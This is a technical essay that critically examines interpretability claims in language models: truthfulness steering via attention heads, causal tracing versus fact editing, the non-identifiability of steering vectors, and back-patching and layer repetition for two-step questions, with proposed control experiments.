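The strength α is the number of standard deviations by which the shift moves the head's activation. The team chose 48 heads and α = 15 after trying various settings on a small share of the questions.

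The shift is the same for every question, so it can't add information in the most direct way, by supplying the answer to a particular question. But it can still change how the model answers in general. For example, it might make the model more cautious, which would help on questions chosen because they tend to elicit confident mistakes.

The main score multiplies the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative, because a model could otherwise score well by repeating "I have no comment", which counts as truthful. Li and colleagues also report multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions on which the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B that other teams had trained to follow instructions.

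| Model | Truthful × informative, before | After | Multiple choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% | 25.7% | 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 27.8% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 33.3% | 38.9% |

Alpaca's score doubled. Some of the gain in truthfulness came from answers becoming less informative. Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, calculated by dividing the main score by the truthful share. Multiple-choice accuracy rose much less than the main score, and for LLaMA-7B it hardly changed. Putting worked examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt raised its main score to 49.5%, so the intervention did not beat the best method that needs no interpretability.

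Two comparisons suggested that the choice of heads and directions mattered. With the strength tuned separately for each option, pushing LLaMA-7B's chosen heads in random directions scored 31.2%, compared with 42.3% for the directions from false to true. Pushing every head in the model scored only 35.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that their work sheds light on how and where the model seems to process truthfulness, and that a subset of heads seems to play an outsized role. They also wrote that they do not claim to understand mechanistically what the intervention does, so reading their result as a mechanistic explanation goes beyond what they said.

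If the heads held a general representation of truth, the same push should also improve accuracy on other factual questions. The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues applied the directions from TruthfulQA to three other sets of questions, and accuracy rose on all of them, for instance from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) repeated the experiment on the chat version of Llama 2-7B, and accuracy fell on all three sets, including from 40.3% to 37.3% on MMLU.

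### Why the ordinary random control misleads

Wang and Veitch repeated the method on Alpaca with the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. As a control, they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, built the shift for each set in the same way, and tried a range of strengths. The heads chosen by probe accuracy did much better than the random sets. If the choice of heads made no difference, a gap this large would have a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

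The control changes both the choice of heads and the quality of their vectors, so this pass is less clear than it looks. The same activations determine which heads are chosen and what vector each one gets. When a head's probe is inaccurate, true and false answers produce similar activations in that head, so the recipe gives it a poor vector.

A simplified case shows how poorly the difference between the averages for true and false answers is estimated when a head's probe is barely better than chance. Suppose each of the head's 128 numbers varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages lie a distance d apart. The best linear probe is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 83% requires d = 1.9, while 51% requires only d = 0.05. With 3,000 answers of each kind, the sampling error in the difference between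 the averages has a typical length of √(128 × 2/3,000), or 0.29, which is almost six times the distance at 51% accuracy.

At the 83% head, this error barely changes the estimated direction, which has a cosine of 0.99 with the real one (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). At the 51% head, the error is almost six times as long as the real difference, and the cosine drops to 0.17. The vectors added to the random heads are therefore mostly noise, so these heads would do badly in this comparison even if steering any head along its real direction worked equally well.

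### Optimised edits at random heads

To separate the choice of heads from the quality of the vectors, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. They used 6,560 pairs of a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻ to the same question. Their training objective, known as IPO, compares the edited model's probabilities π with the original model's probabilities π₀:

g = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

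Training minimises (g − 1/(2τ))² over all the pairs, so the loss is lowest when the odds of the true answer over the false one have risen by a fixed factor. At τ = 0.1, the smallest value the team used, the target for g is 5, which multiplies those odds by about 148.

The edit itself is a rank-1 update, meaning that within a layer it can only add multiples of a single vector to the residual stream. If o is the list of all the head outputs in a layer and W is the matrix that writes them into the stream, the edit adds

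(a · o) W b

Here b replaces θ from the original method and determines what the edit adds. The number a · o sets the edit's strength, which varies with the input. Wang and Veitch restricted the edit to chosen heads by fixing b at zero for all other heads.

At the 16 probed heads, this edit worked far better than the original shift. It matched the benchmark for full fine-tuning, an edit of the same type with access to every attention head. But the same training often did just as well at the random sets of heads that had failed before, so its success at the probed heads is not strong evidence that truthfulness resides there.

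Editing 16 heads may give the optimiser too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit at each. Five of the edits matched the benchmark, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 heads are typical, editing any one of about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would be enough, though with so small a sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 410.

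This also explains why random sets of 16 do so well. If 21% of heads suffice alone, the chance that a random set of 16 includes at least one such head is 1 − 0.79¹⁶, or about 98%. The optimiser can then use that head and leave the rest nearly unchanged. A wrong choice of 16 heads would therefore produce the gain almost as reliably as a right one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

However, the test doesn't fully isolate the chosen heads. As Wang and Veitch describe the edit, only b is confined to them, while a uses the output of all 32 heads in the layer. The strength of an edit made through a random head might therefore depend on the output of a probed head in the same layer. For a single head, b has 128 trained numbers and a has 4,096. A cleaner test would confine a as well, or use a constant strength, which Wang and Veitch mention as an alternative.

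### What success at other heads shows

Success at a random head shows that the behaviour can be changed from outside the probed heads, but not that the probed heads do nothing. A trained edit may add truthful behaviour to the model instead of drawing on what is already there. Every head writes into the shared residual stream, so an optimiser can use a head to insert a signal that the head never carries in the unmodified model.

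But if training can add the behaviour at a random head, it can also add it at a probed head, so success there is no evidence of what the probed head normally does. For a more direct test, researchers could ablate the probed heads in the unmodified model and see whether this reduces its truthful answers more than ablating other heads of similar overall importance does.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Wang and Veitch point out that an edit trivially shows that the behaviour can be changed from that location. Someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads needs a much stronger claim, that those heads are necessary or even unique. If an edit elsewhere can change the behaviour, the monitor may miss the change.

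With optimised edits, the probed heads still gave slightly better multiple-choice scores than random heads, although the lead was smaller than with the original shift. Multiple choice measures how the model ranks answers that someone else wrote. A model can rank a true answer above a false one while giving both a low probability, and then write something different. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may be special for the model's knowledge but not for the text it writes, and add that their results are not rigorous evidence even for that.

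Yin and colleagues ran a larger test of the multiple-choice advantage. They edited about 3% of each model's heads, training a constant offset for each one. The offset does not depend on neighbouring heads, so it avoids the gap in the rank-1 edit. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA.

| Model | No intervention | Original shift | Trained offsets at random heads | Trained offsets at probed heads |
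|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 29.7% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 32.7% | 54.3% | 56.5% |

The probed heads beat random heads in all three models, by a wide margin in Llama 2-7B and a narrow one in the other two. But most of the improvement came from training the offsets, because random heads produced 63% of the probed heads' gain in Llama 2-7B and more than 90% in the others. On a separate test of reasoning about family relationships, random heads beat probed heads in all three models. The probes therefore seem to find heads that are somewhat easier to use for ranking answers on TruthfulQA, which is a much weaker claim than that these heads encode truthfulness.

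Which heads appear to encode truth also depends on the probe. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and averaged activations over several tokens. On the chat version of Llama 2-7B, multiple-choice accuracy rose to 50.2%, compared with 36.4% for the original method. The new probes also detected information about truth in many more heads than the linear ones had.

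### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Researchers had already met the same problem with individual facts. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that aims to find where a model holds a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", researchers add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns:

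tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.47, the effect there would be about one half.

ROME replaces a fact by making a rank-1 change to the weights of one MLP, in a layer chosen using averaged tracing results. ROME works well, which seems to support the tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results and editing success agree for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, gets right, and edited each one at several layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

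At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages somewhat overstate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so nearly all the variance came from that layer, and tracing had little left to explain. But the result held on measures with more room to vary. When Hase and colleagues scored edits by whether they carried over to paraphrases of the prompt, layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points.

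The team then tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and three other editing methods. Across all of these, tracing added at most 3.2 points to the explained variance in the main score. That maximum came from an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject.

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing and editing answer different questions, without concluding that tracing is wrong. The question for tracing is where a model carries a fact as it runs, and for editing it is where an engineer can best intervene to change the answer. Many layers could hold a given fact, only some happen to do so, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this view, a successful edit at the traced layer adds no evidence that the fact is stored there, because an edit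 at another layer would probably have succeeded too.

More recent work also finds a gap between the two questions, though not in every case. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success layer by layer in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The two measures were closely correlated across layers in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98) but not in Dream. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) challenges the parallel assumption that confining changes to particular weights indicates effective knowledge removal.

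A different kind of localisation may do better. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that choosing components only by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often helps no more than updating the whole model. They instead looked for the MLP layers that add a fact to the model's internal representation of a subject, before later components turn the fact into an answer. For athletes, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose sharply.

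Edits at those layers held up better when the team asked the same question as multiple choice, and when it retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half returned. The comparisons included edits to randomly chosen MLPs. These tests are more informative than checking for immediate success, because an edit that only overrides the answer can succeed on the original prompt and still leave the old fact recoverable in other ways.

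### Many vectors with the same effect

Even at a single location, a successful vector need not be the one the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short mathematical argument. For a small push of strength α along a vector v, the logits change approximately as

new logits ≈ old logits + αJv

The Jacobian J gives how much each logit responds to a small change in each activation. If Ju = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have the same first-order effect on the output. The same is true if we add any multiple of u to v, so infinitely many vectors have this effect, and we can't tell from the output which of them matches the model's own representation.

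In a model with three activations x, y and z and two logits, x + z and y + z, adding the vector v = (1, 0, 0) to the activations raises the first logit by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding u = (−1, −1, 1) changes neither logit. Adding v + u = (0, −1, 1) therefore has exactly the same effect on the logits as adding v, although the two vectors are at right angles. A researcher who named v "the truth direction" because it worked would have had equally good grounds for giving that name to v + u.

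The argument needs a vector u that J maps to zero, and such a vector may not exist. A language model has far more logits than activations in its residual stream, so J could in principle map every direction to some change in the logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that many directions produce only small changes, which makes the equivalence approximate. J also varies from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent in general only if u has no effect on the logits for any prompt. The result covers only pushes small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

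To test the idea, the researchers steered two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, on five traits including truthfulness and formality. They added random vectors at right angles to v and used automatic classifiers to measure the change in the trait. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also compared v with a vector extracted by a different method. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

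These results are weaker support than they appear. Two vectors will also look equivalent if neither has much effect on the trait, so each difference needs to be compared with the effect of v itself. In the main test, the added vectors had a length of 1, which would be a minor change if v was much longer. In another test, which included new kinds of prompt, the difference for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the original kind, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

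The logits are more direct evidence against the claim that the added vectors have no effect. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as v, the logits moved by 54–105% as much as under v alone. A vector with Ju = 0 would have left them unchanged. The researchers stress that this movement was 27–53% smaller than the distance between the logits under v and under a random vector. But replacing v with a random vector removes the effect of v as well as adding a new one, and the second distance includes both changes. If v and the random vector move the logits equally far in unrelated directions, the ratio of the first distance to the second is 1/√2, or 0.71, by Pythagoras's theorem. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

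Their estimate of how many directions have no effect on the model has a similar problem. They measured the directions in which activations vary across 200 prompts and found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can still have a large effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect. The mathematical result still holds wherever its conditions are met, and it is enough to show that steering successfully with a vector does not prove the model itself uses that vector. The experiments do not establish how often very different vectors are interchangeable.

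### Testing whether the model uses the edited value

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested more than whether an intervention changes a model's answer. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. If the model computes from that value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so on 80% of items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for equally constrained edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which a simple push towards one answer could not achieve.

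Ordinary steering gave quite different results. Shih and colleagues built steering vectors for translating English into Spanish in a Llama model and for putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model. The vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without a proper demonstration of the task. When the researchers shrank them to that typical length, the effect almost disappeared. Replacing the activation at the same layer with the model's own activation from a run with a proper demonstration also had almost no effect. The team tested one task and one layer per model, so other settings may differ, but in these two the successful vector did not restore a state that the model normally reaches at that layer.

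The truthfulness shift is also much larger than the natural difference between true and false answers. If activations follow a bell curve, a probe accuracy of 83% means that the averages for true and false answers are less than two standard deviations apart, while Li and colleagues shifted each head's activations by 15. A test similar to that of Shih and colleagues would use a shift of natural size and look for effects specific to truth. If a head holds the model's estimate of whether a statement is true, shifting that estimate towards "true" while the model reads a false statement should make the model more likely to endorse the statement. A general push towards caution would make the model less likely to endorse any statement, true or false.

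## Feeding later layers back into earlier ones to fix two-step questions

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) copied a model's activations from later layers back into earlier ones while it answered the same question. This could correct 32–66% of the model's wrong answers to certain two-step questions, which they took as support for their explanation of the failures. But they counted a question as corrected if any of several hundred such patches worked, so some of the gain may come from the number of tries.

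### The second step starts too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was Lennon's spouse. Lennon is the bridge entity, meaning he connects the two facts but isn't named in the question.

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata. For each of six models, they removed the questions the model could answer by a shortcut, such as giving "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is". They then collected between 202 and 595 cases per model where it answered each step correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong, so missing facts don't explain these failures.

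To see what a model had worked out at each layer, they used a technique called Patchscopes. It copies an activation into a placeholder in another prompt, one that leads the model to describe whatever the placeholder stands for. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the activation probably held information about him. The results suggested three stages:

1. In early layers, at the word "Imagine", the model works out that the performer is Lennon.
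2. In middle layers, attention carries this information to the last position in the question.
3. In later layers, at the last position, the model finds Lennon's spouse and produces the answer.

On this account, the model fails when it works out the bridge entity too late. By the time the second step begins, the activation may have passed the layers that hold the second fact. Early layers must hold facts of this kind, because the model uses those layers for the first step.

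The timing fits the account only loosely. If lateness causes the failures, the bridge entity should appear later in failed questions than in successful ones. It did in four of the six models, by an average of 0.2 to 3.0 layers, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. One of those two was Pythia 6.9B, the model on which the patches worked best.

### Back-patching and its success rate

Biran and colleagues reasoned that, if the second step starts too late, sending a late activation back to an early layer should help. Their method, back-patching, works as follows:

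1. Run the question and record the activation at one position after a source layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the question again and, at the same position, replace the activation after an earlier target layer, say layer 5, with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and the model write its answer.

The researchers tried every pair of source and target layers, first at the last token of "Imagine" and then at the last token of the question.

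| Model | Layer pairs | Failures corrected at "Imagine" | Failures corrected at the last token | Chance per pair that would give the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% | 0.11% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% | 0.06% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% | 0.13% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% | 0.03% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% | 0.22% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% | 0.16% |

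The paper also reports that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers correct. The same rule applies here, so a question counts if at least one pair of layers leaves its answer correct. A pair that corrected some failures could therefore have made many correct answers wrong without lowering that figure.

### How far several hundred tries can go

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs in which the source comes after the target. Suppose that back-patching does nothing useful, but that each patch disturbs the model enough to have a 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by luck. If the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds would be

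1 − (1 − 0.002)⁴⁹⁶ = 0.63

So 63% of the failures would count as corrected, although any single patch would correct only one failure in 500. The last column of the table gives the chance per pair that would produce each model's higher success rate in this way, and none exceeds 0.22%. Chances this small are plausible, because the model has learned both facts and the right answer is probably among its top candidates.

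Biran and colleagues openly describe the result as what the best choice of layers could achieve, and say that back-patching is not a practical method because only some patches work. But using the correct answer to choose a patch is like grading only the best of 496 attempts.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, however. Each layer adds only its own contribution to the residual stream, so the activations after layers 20 and 21 are usually similar, and copying either into layer 5 will often lead to the same answer. Suppose the 496 pairs behaved like 50 groups whose members succeed or fail together. A 0.2% chance per group would then correct only 10% of failures, and correcting 63% would require a chance of about 2%. Questions also differ in difficulty. Many patches may correct a question where the right answer was a close second, while none may correct one where it ranked far down.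 For a given average chance of success, this variation also lowers the share of failures that luck can correct.

The number of pairs doesn't explain the differences between models either. If each pair independently had a 0.2% chance of correcting a failure, luck would correct 99.8% of the failures of the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, compared with the 58% observed. LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than the three 32-layer models but the lowest success rate.

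The pattern of successful layers answers the objection better. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at "Imagine" succeeded more often with low source layers, and never with the highest target layers. At the last token, the best patches ran from upper layers to lower ones. If every pair of layers had the same small chance of succeeding by luck, the successes would be spread evenly, so this simple version of the objection is wrong.

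Selection could still explain the successes if the chance of success depends on the layers. A late change at "Imagine" can have little effect, whatever it contains, because attention has already carried most of the relevant information to the last position. At the last token, copying across many layers disturbs the model more than copying across a few. It also gives the model more extra computation, so other causes could produce success with the same layers. To settle how much selection contributes, we would need to know what share of failures the best single pair of layers corrects, but the published pattern shows only how successes are distributed among pairs.

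### Extra layers and competing answers

Even without selection, a gain could come from extra computation. In the example above, the activation passes through 20 layers before the researchers copy it and 27 more afterwards, a total of 47 in a model with 32. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching in a way gives the model more layers to finish its work. In their account, this is the point of the method, since the model had run out of suitable layers. But more layers might also help a model with any question on which it was undecided, including one with no second step.

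A patch could also work by weakening a competitor. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) examined 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", in which all three entities are people. It compared how LLaMA 2 7B ranked the right answer (Leopold), the bridge entity (Mozart's mother, Maria) and Mozart's own spouse (Constanze). The right answer ranked first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4% and Mozart's own spouse in 5.3%. The bridge entity therefore ranked first in almost nine in ten of the cases where the right answer did not.

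Yu and colleagues traced these errors to the word "mother". At that position, the upper layers already favour "Maria", because it correctly completes "Mozart's mother is". When attention carries this information to the last position, it strengthens "Leopold" a little and "Maria" more. This partly agrees with the too-late account, because the information arrives after the layers that would normally elaborate on Maria. But Yu and colleagues also found that layers from about 20 to 31 store knowledge linking her to her spouse. If so, the late layers do not simply lack the second fact, and a patch could correct the answer by disrupting the bridge entity's advantage over the correct answer, without letting the model look up anything new.

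In the original data, Patchscopes recovered the right final answer from the last position in 33–65% of the failures, depending on the model. Back-patching at the same position succeeded at similar rates, from 36% to 62%. In many failures, the model may therefore have computed the right answer but still output a different one.

That evidence needs some caution, because Patchscopes is itself a kind of back-patching. It sends an activation through the model's layers again, so the model may work out the answer during the test. The test was also generous, because Biran and colleagues inserted each activation at every possible layer, sampled three texts each time, and counted a success if any one text named the entity. In a 32-layer model, that makes about 96 texts per source layer.

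### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute the order of events that the too-late account depends on. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that need up to four facts, with every intermediate entity listed. They kept only the questions for which the model answered each step and the full question correctly. They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity could be read from the last token of the subject (the entity named in the question) or of the whole question.

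If the model works through the steps in order, the first bridge entity should appear before the final answer. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer often appeared first. This pattern, called layer-order inversion, became more common as questions grew longer.

| Facts needed | Questions on which both entities could be read | Final answer readable before the first bridge entity | Average first layer of the bridge entity, at the subject | Average first layer of the final answer, at the last token |
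|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Liu and colleagues write that two-step questions show no inversion. This is true on average, but more than a third of individual two-step questions do show it. The averages for longer questions are also less clearly inverted than the effect's name suggests. In GPT-J, the final answer appeared after the first bridge entity at every question length. On four-step questions, for instance, the final answer appeared at layer 9.5 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.4.

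Readings from the earliest layers are also noisy. The researchers note that Patchscopes can produce near-random text there, which may name a common entity, such as a country, by accident. They tried two filters that each discarded the 90% of texts least similar to the question. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer still appeared first on average, but its lead fell from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with the other.

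Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls facts and then extracts the answer, rather than working through the two steps in a fixed order. Early layers recall many facts that might be relevant, each with some probability, and deeper attention layers pick out the answer. The words of the question can prompt recall of the final answer directly, before the model has identified the bridge entity. On this view, the model fails when early layers recall the answer too weakly or later layers don't pick it out strongly enough.

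To test whether early recall matters, the researchers replaced activations in a normal run with ones from a run in which noise obscured the subject, then measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early activations near the end of the question did more damage than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. The same replacement did much less damage in Llama 3. Since the clearest inversion was in Llama 3, the two strongest results come from different models, and the proposal is less well supported than either result alone suggests.

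Liu and colleagues reinterpret back-patching without running it again. In their account, placing a late activation in an early layer makes up for weak recall by raising the chance that the early layers retrieve the answer. The too-late account instead attributes the success to the bridge entity in the late activation, which lets the early layers look up the second fact about it. The accounts conflict on whether the model must identify Lennon before it can retrieve Ono. But both predict that copying upper-layer activations into lower layers at the last token will correct failures, so that result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them.

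The disagreement is narrower for the two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied. Liu and colleagues accept that the model may be most likely to answer such questions by working through the steps in order, and deny only that this is a fixed procedure. On that view, the model could have worked through the steps in order or taken another route on any given failure, and correcting the failure with a patch doesn't show which.

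### A model with a built-in route back

Yu and colleagues turned the remedy into a permanent part of the model. Their method, also called back attention, lets a low layer attend to the outputs of higher ones. After an ordinary run, the low layer's activations h_low look for relevant information in the activations h_high from higher layers, at any available position:

B = softmax(h_low W_Q (h_high W_K)ᵀ / √d) h_high W_V W_O

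The matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are new trained weights, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The model adds B to the low layer's input and reruns from that layer. Unlike back-patching, the method doesn't need the correct answers at inference time, because it learns during training how to choose what to feed back.

The best-controlled test used small transformers trained from scratch on sums of two or three numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%, and an ordinary two-layer model 92.5%. Since all three trained on the same sums, extra training data cannot explain the gain. But an ordinary second layer helped almost as much as back attention, as one would expect if the benefit came from more computation rather than from correcting steps that happen in the wrong layers.

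They then inserted back attention at layer 6 of existing language models and trained it for five tasks. They chose layer 6 because back attention had worked best there for sums in an earlier LLaMA model, raising accuracy from 67.1% to 93.2%. The table gives accuracy before and after adding back attention for three of the five tasks.

| Model | Two-step facts | Arithmetic word problems (MultiArith) | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) |
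|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% → 47.8% | 21.1% → 88.9% | 65.1% → 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% → 42.7% | 30.0% → 86.2% | 65.4% → 87.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% → 37.0% | 15.0% → 52.8% | 62.0% → 86.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% → 40.1% | 47.2% for the modified model, 26.1% before | 71.5% → 87.8% |

Across all five tasks, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.9% to 77.0%, with new weights equal to 0.002% of the size of an 8-billion-weight model. The gains are large, and nobody chose a different patch for each question after seeing the answer.

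The baseline is weak, though, because the figures compare a model with trained additions to the same model without them. Some of the gain could come from the added weights learning what form the answers take, or which answers are common, rather than from the later layers' feedback. A fairer baseline would add the same number of weights at the same layer and train them on the same examples, but without input from the later layers. The difference in performance between the two trained models would measure what the feedback contributes.

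Yu and colleagues show the new part's attention for "Mozart's mother's spouse is" as evidence that it works as intended. It brings information from layers 27–30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last position, where they argue that information was missing. This is more specific evidence than a rise in accuracy, and we wouldn't expect it if the new part only removed noise. But it is one example, and it shows what a model learned to do after the change. The original model had no such route, so adding one successfully can't prove that its absence caused the original errors.

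### Repeating layers without retraining

If extra computation were enough to improve performance, repeating layers should help even on questions without a bridge entity. Several teams tested this on otherwise unchanged models.

Simply repeating layers usually hurts performance. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran a block of layers three times in Gemma 2 2B on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. They tried every possible block, and each one lowered accuracy, probably because the layers after the block received activations unlike those they received in training. Back-patching also sends activations to layers that don't normally receive them, so its successes are unlikely to come simply from having more layers.

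Gentler repetition may help a little. Lys and colleagues averaged the repeated block's outputs with the activation from the ordinary run. They chose the block that did best on the pronoun test and used it for the other tests, so those other results are largely free of selection bias. The largest gain was on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.4%. That gain is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Random noise of matching size gave 24.8%.

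Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, replaced one full pass through a block with K smaller steps. If g(x) is the block's normal output for input x, each step is

new x = x + (g(x) − x) / K

With K = 2, for example, the model goes halfway towards the block's output, runs the block again from there, and goes halfway once more. The activation ends up near where it would normally be, which protects the later layers. Variants of this method raised accuracy by up to 2.64 points when applied to a few middle layers, with the largest gain coming from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a broad knowledge test. Applying the method to all 28 layers of a smaller Qwen3 model cut average accuracy by 27.7 points.

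Choosing the layers separately for each question gives far larger gains. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, searched for sequences of layers that led a model to the right answer on mathematics problems, using the answer key to judge success. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-8B normally scored 42.3%. The search raised this to 70.3% when it could only repeat layers, and to 92.4% when it could both repeat and skip them.

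But skipping alone raised the score to 67.1%. A model that skips layers does less computation, so extra computation cannot explain this gain, which is 89% as large as the gain from repeating. In Llama 3.2 3B it was only 44% as large, so repetition probably has a separate benefit in some models. Across models, 34% of the wrong answers could be corrected using fewer layers than a normal run. The team also trained a small network to choose the layers from the question alone and report that it improves accuracy, so the gains are not all luck. Still, a search that uses the answer key can correct many wrong answers without giving a model any more computation.

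Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) ran the best controls, in *There Is No Free Loop*. They repeated layers in Qwen3-8B without retraining, raising the number of layer passes from 36 to 45. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on school mathematics and from 76.0% to 76.6% on harder problems, but neither gain was statistically significant. They also trained models to use repeated layers and compared each with a control trained the same way on the same data without repetition. Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, outperformed its control after post-training, scoring 48.3% against 44.2%. The models with 4 and 9 billion weights showed no significant gain.

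Even that gain arose partly because small models often repeat the same text until they reach the length limit and never give an answer. A rule that cut the reasoning short and made the model answer raised the small model without repeated layers from 44% to 54%, a larger gain than repeating layers had produced. With the rule applied to both models, the one with repeated layers still led, but by less. The back attention results above don't include a comparison of this kind.

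These tests mostly cover mathematics and general knowledge, so they don't rule out a special benefit for two-step facts. But they make it less likely that the extra layers in back-patching would, on their own, correct a third to two-thirds of failures if researchers had to choose the layers in advance.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

To measure the effect of selection, researchers could choose one pair of layers using half of the failed questions and test it on the other half. If each pair corrects a question only by chance, 0.2% of the time, the chosen pair will correct almost none of the questions in the second half. If the second step regularly starts too late, one pair should correct a substantial share of them, at least among questions where the model computes the bridge entity at similar layers.

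Researchers should also test the same pair on questions the model already answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, and the patch corrects 10% of the failures but spoils 20% of the correct answers. The model gains 60 answers and loses 80, so its accuracy falls. The original success rates could be the same even if this happened.

One-step questions that the model fails would help test whether extra computation explains the gain. "The spouse of John Lennon is" has no bridge entity, so it has no second step that could start too late. If back-patching corrects such questions as often as two-step ones, with the same number of tries, the gain doesn't support the too-late account. No patch can retrieve a fact the model never learned, so suitable questions would be ones the model fails in one wording but answers in another. This matches the original condition that the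 model knew both facts.

A further control would replace the copied activation with random noise of the same size, at the same layers and with the same number of tries. In the half-trained Pythia model, noise did almost as well as the real patch. A more demanding test would copy the activation from a question about a song by a different performer. If the patch works by delivering the bridge entity to layers that can look up the spouse, the model should name that performer's spouse. Noise or a weakened competitor would not produce that name.

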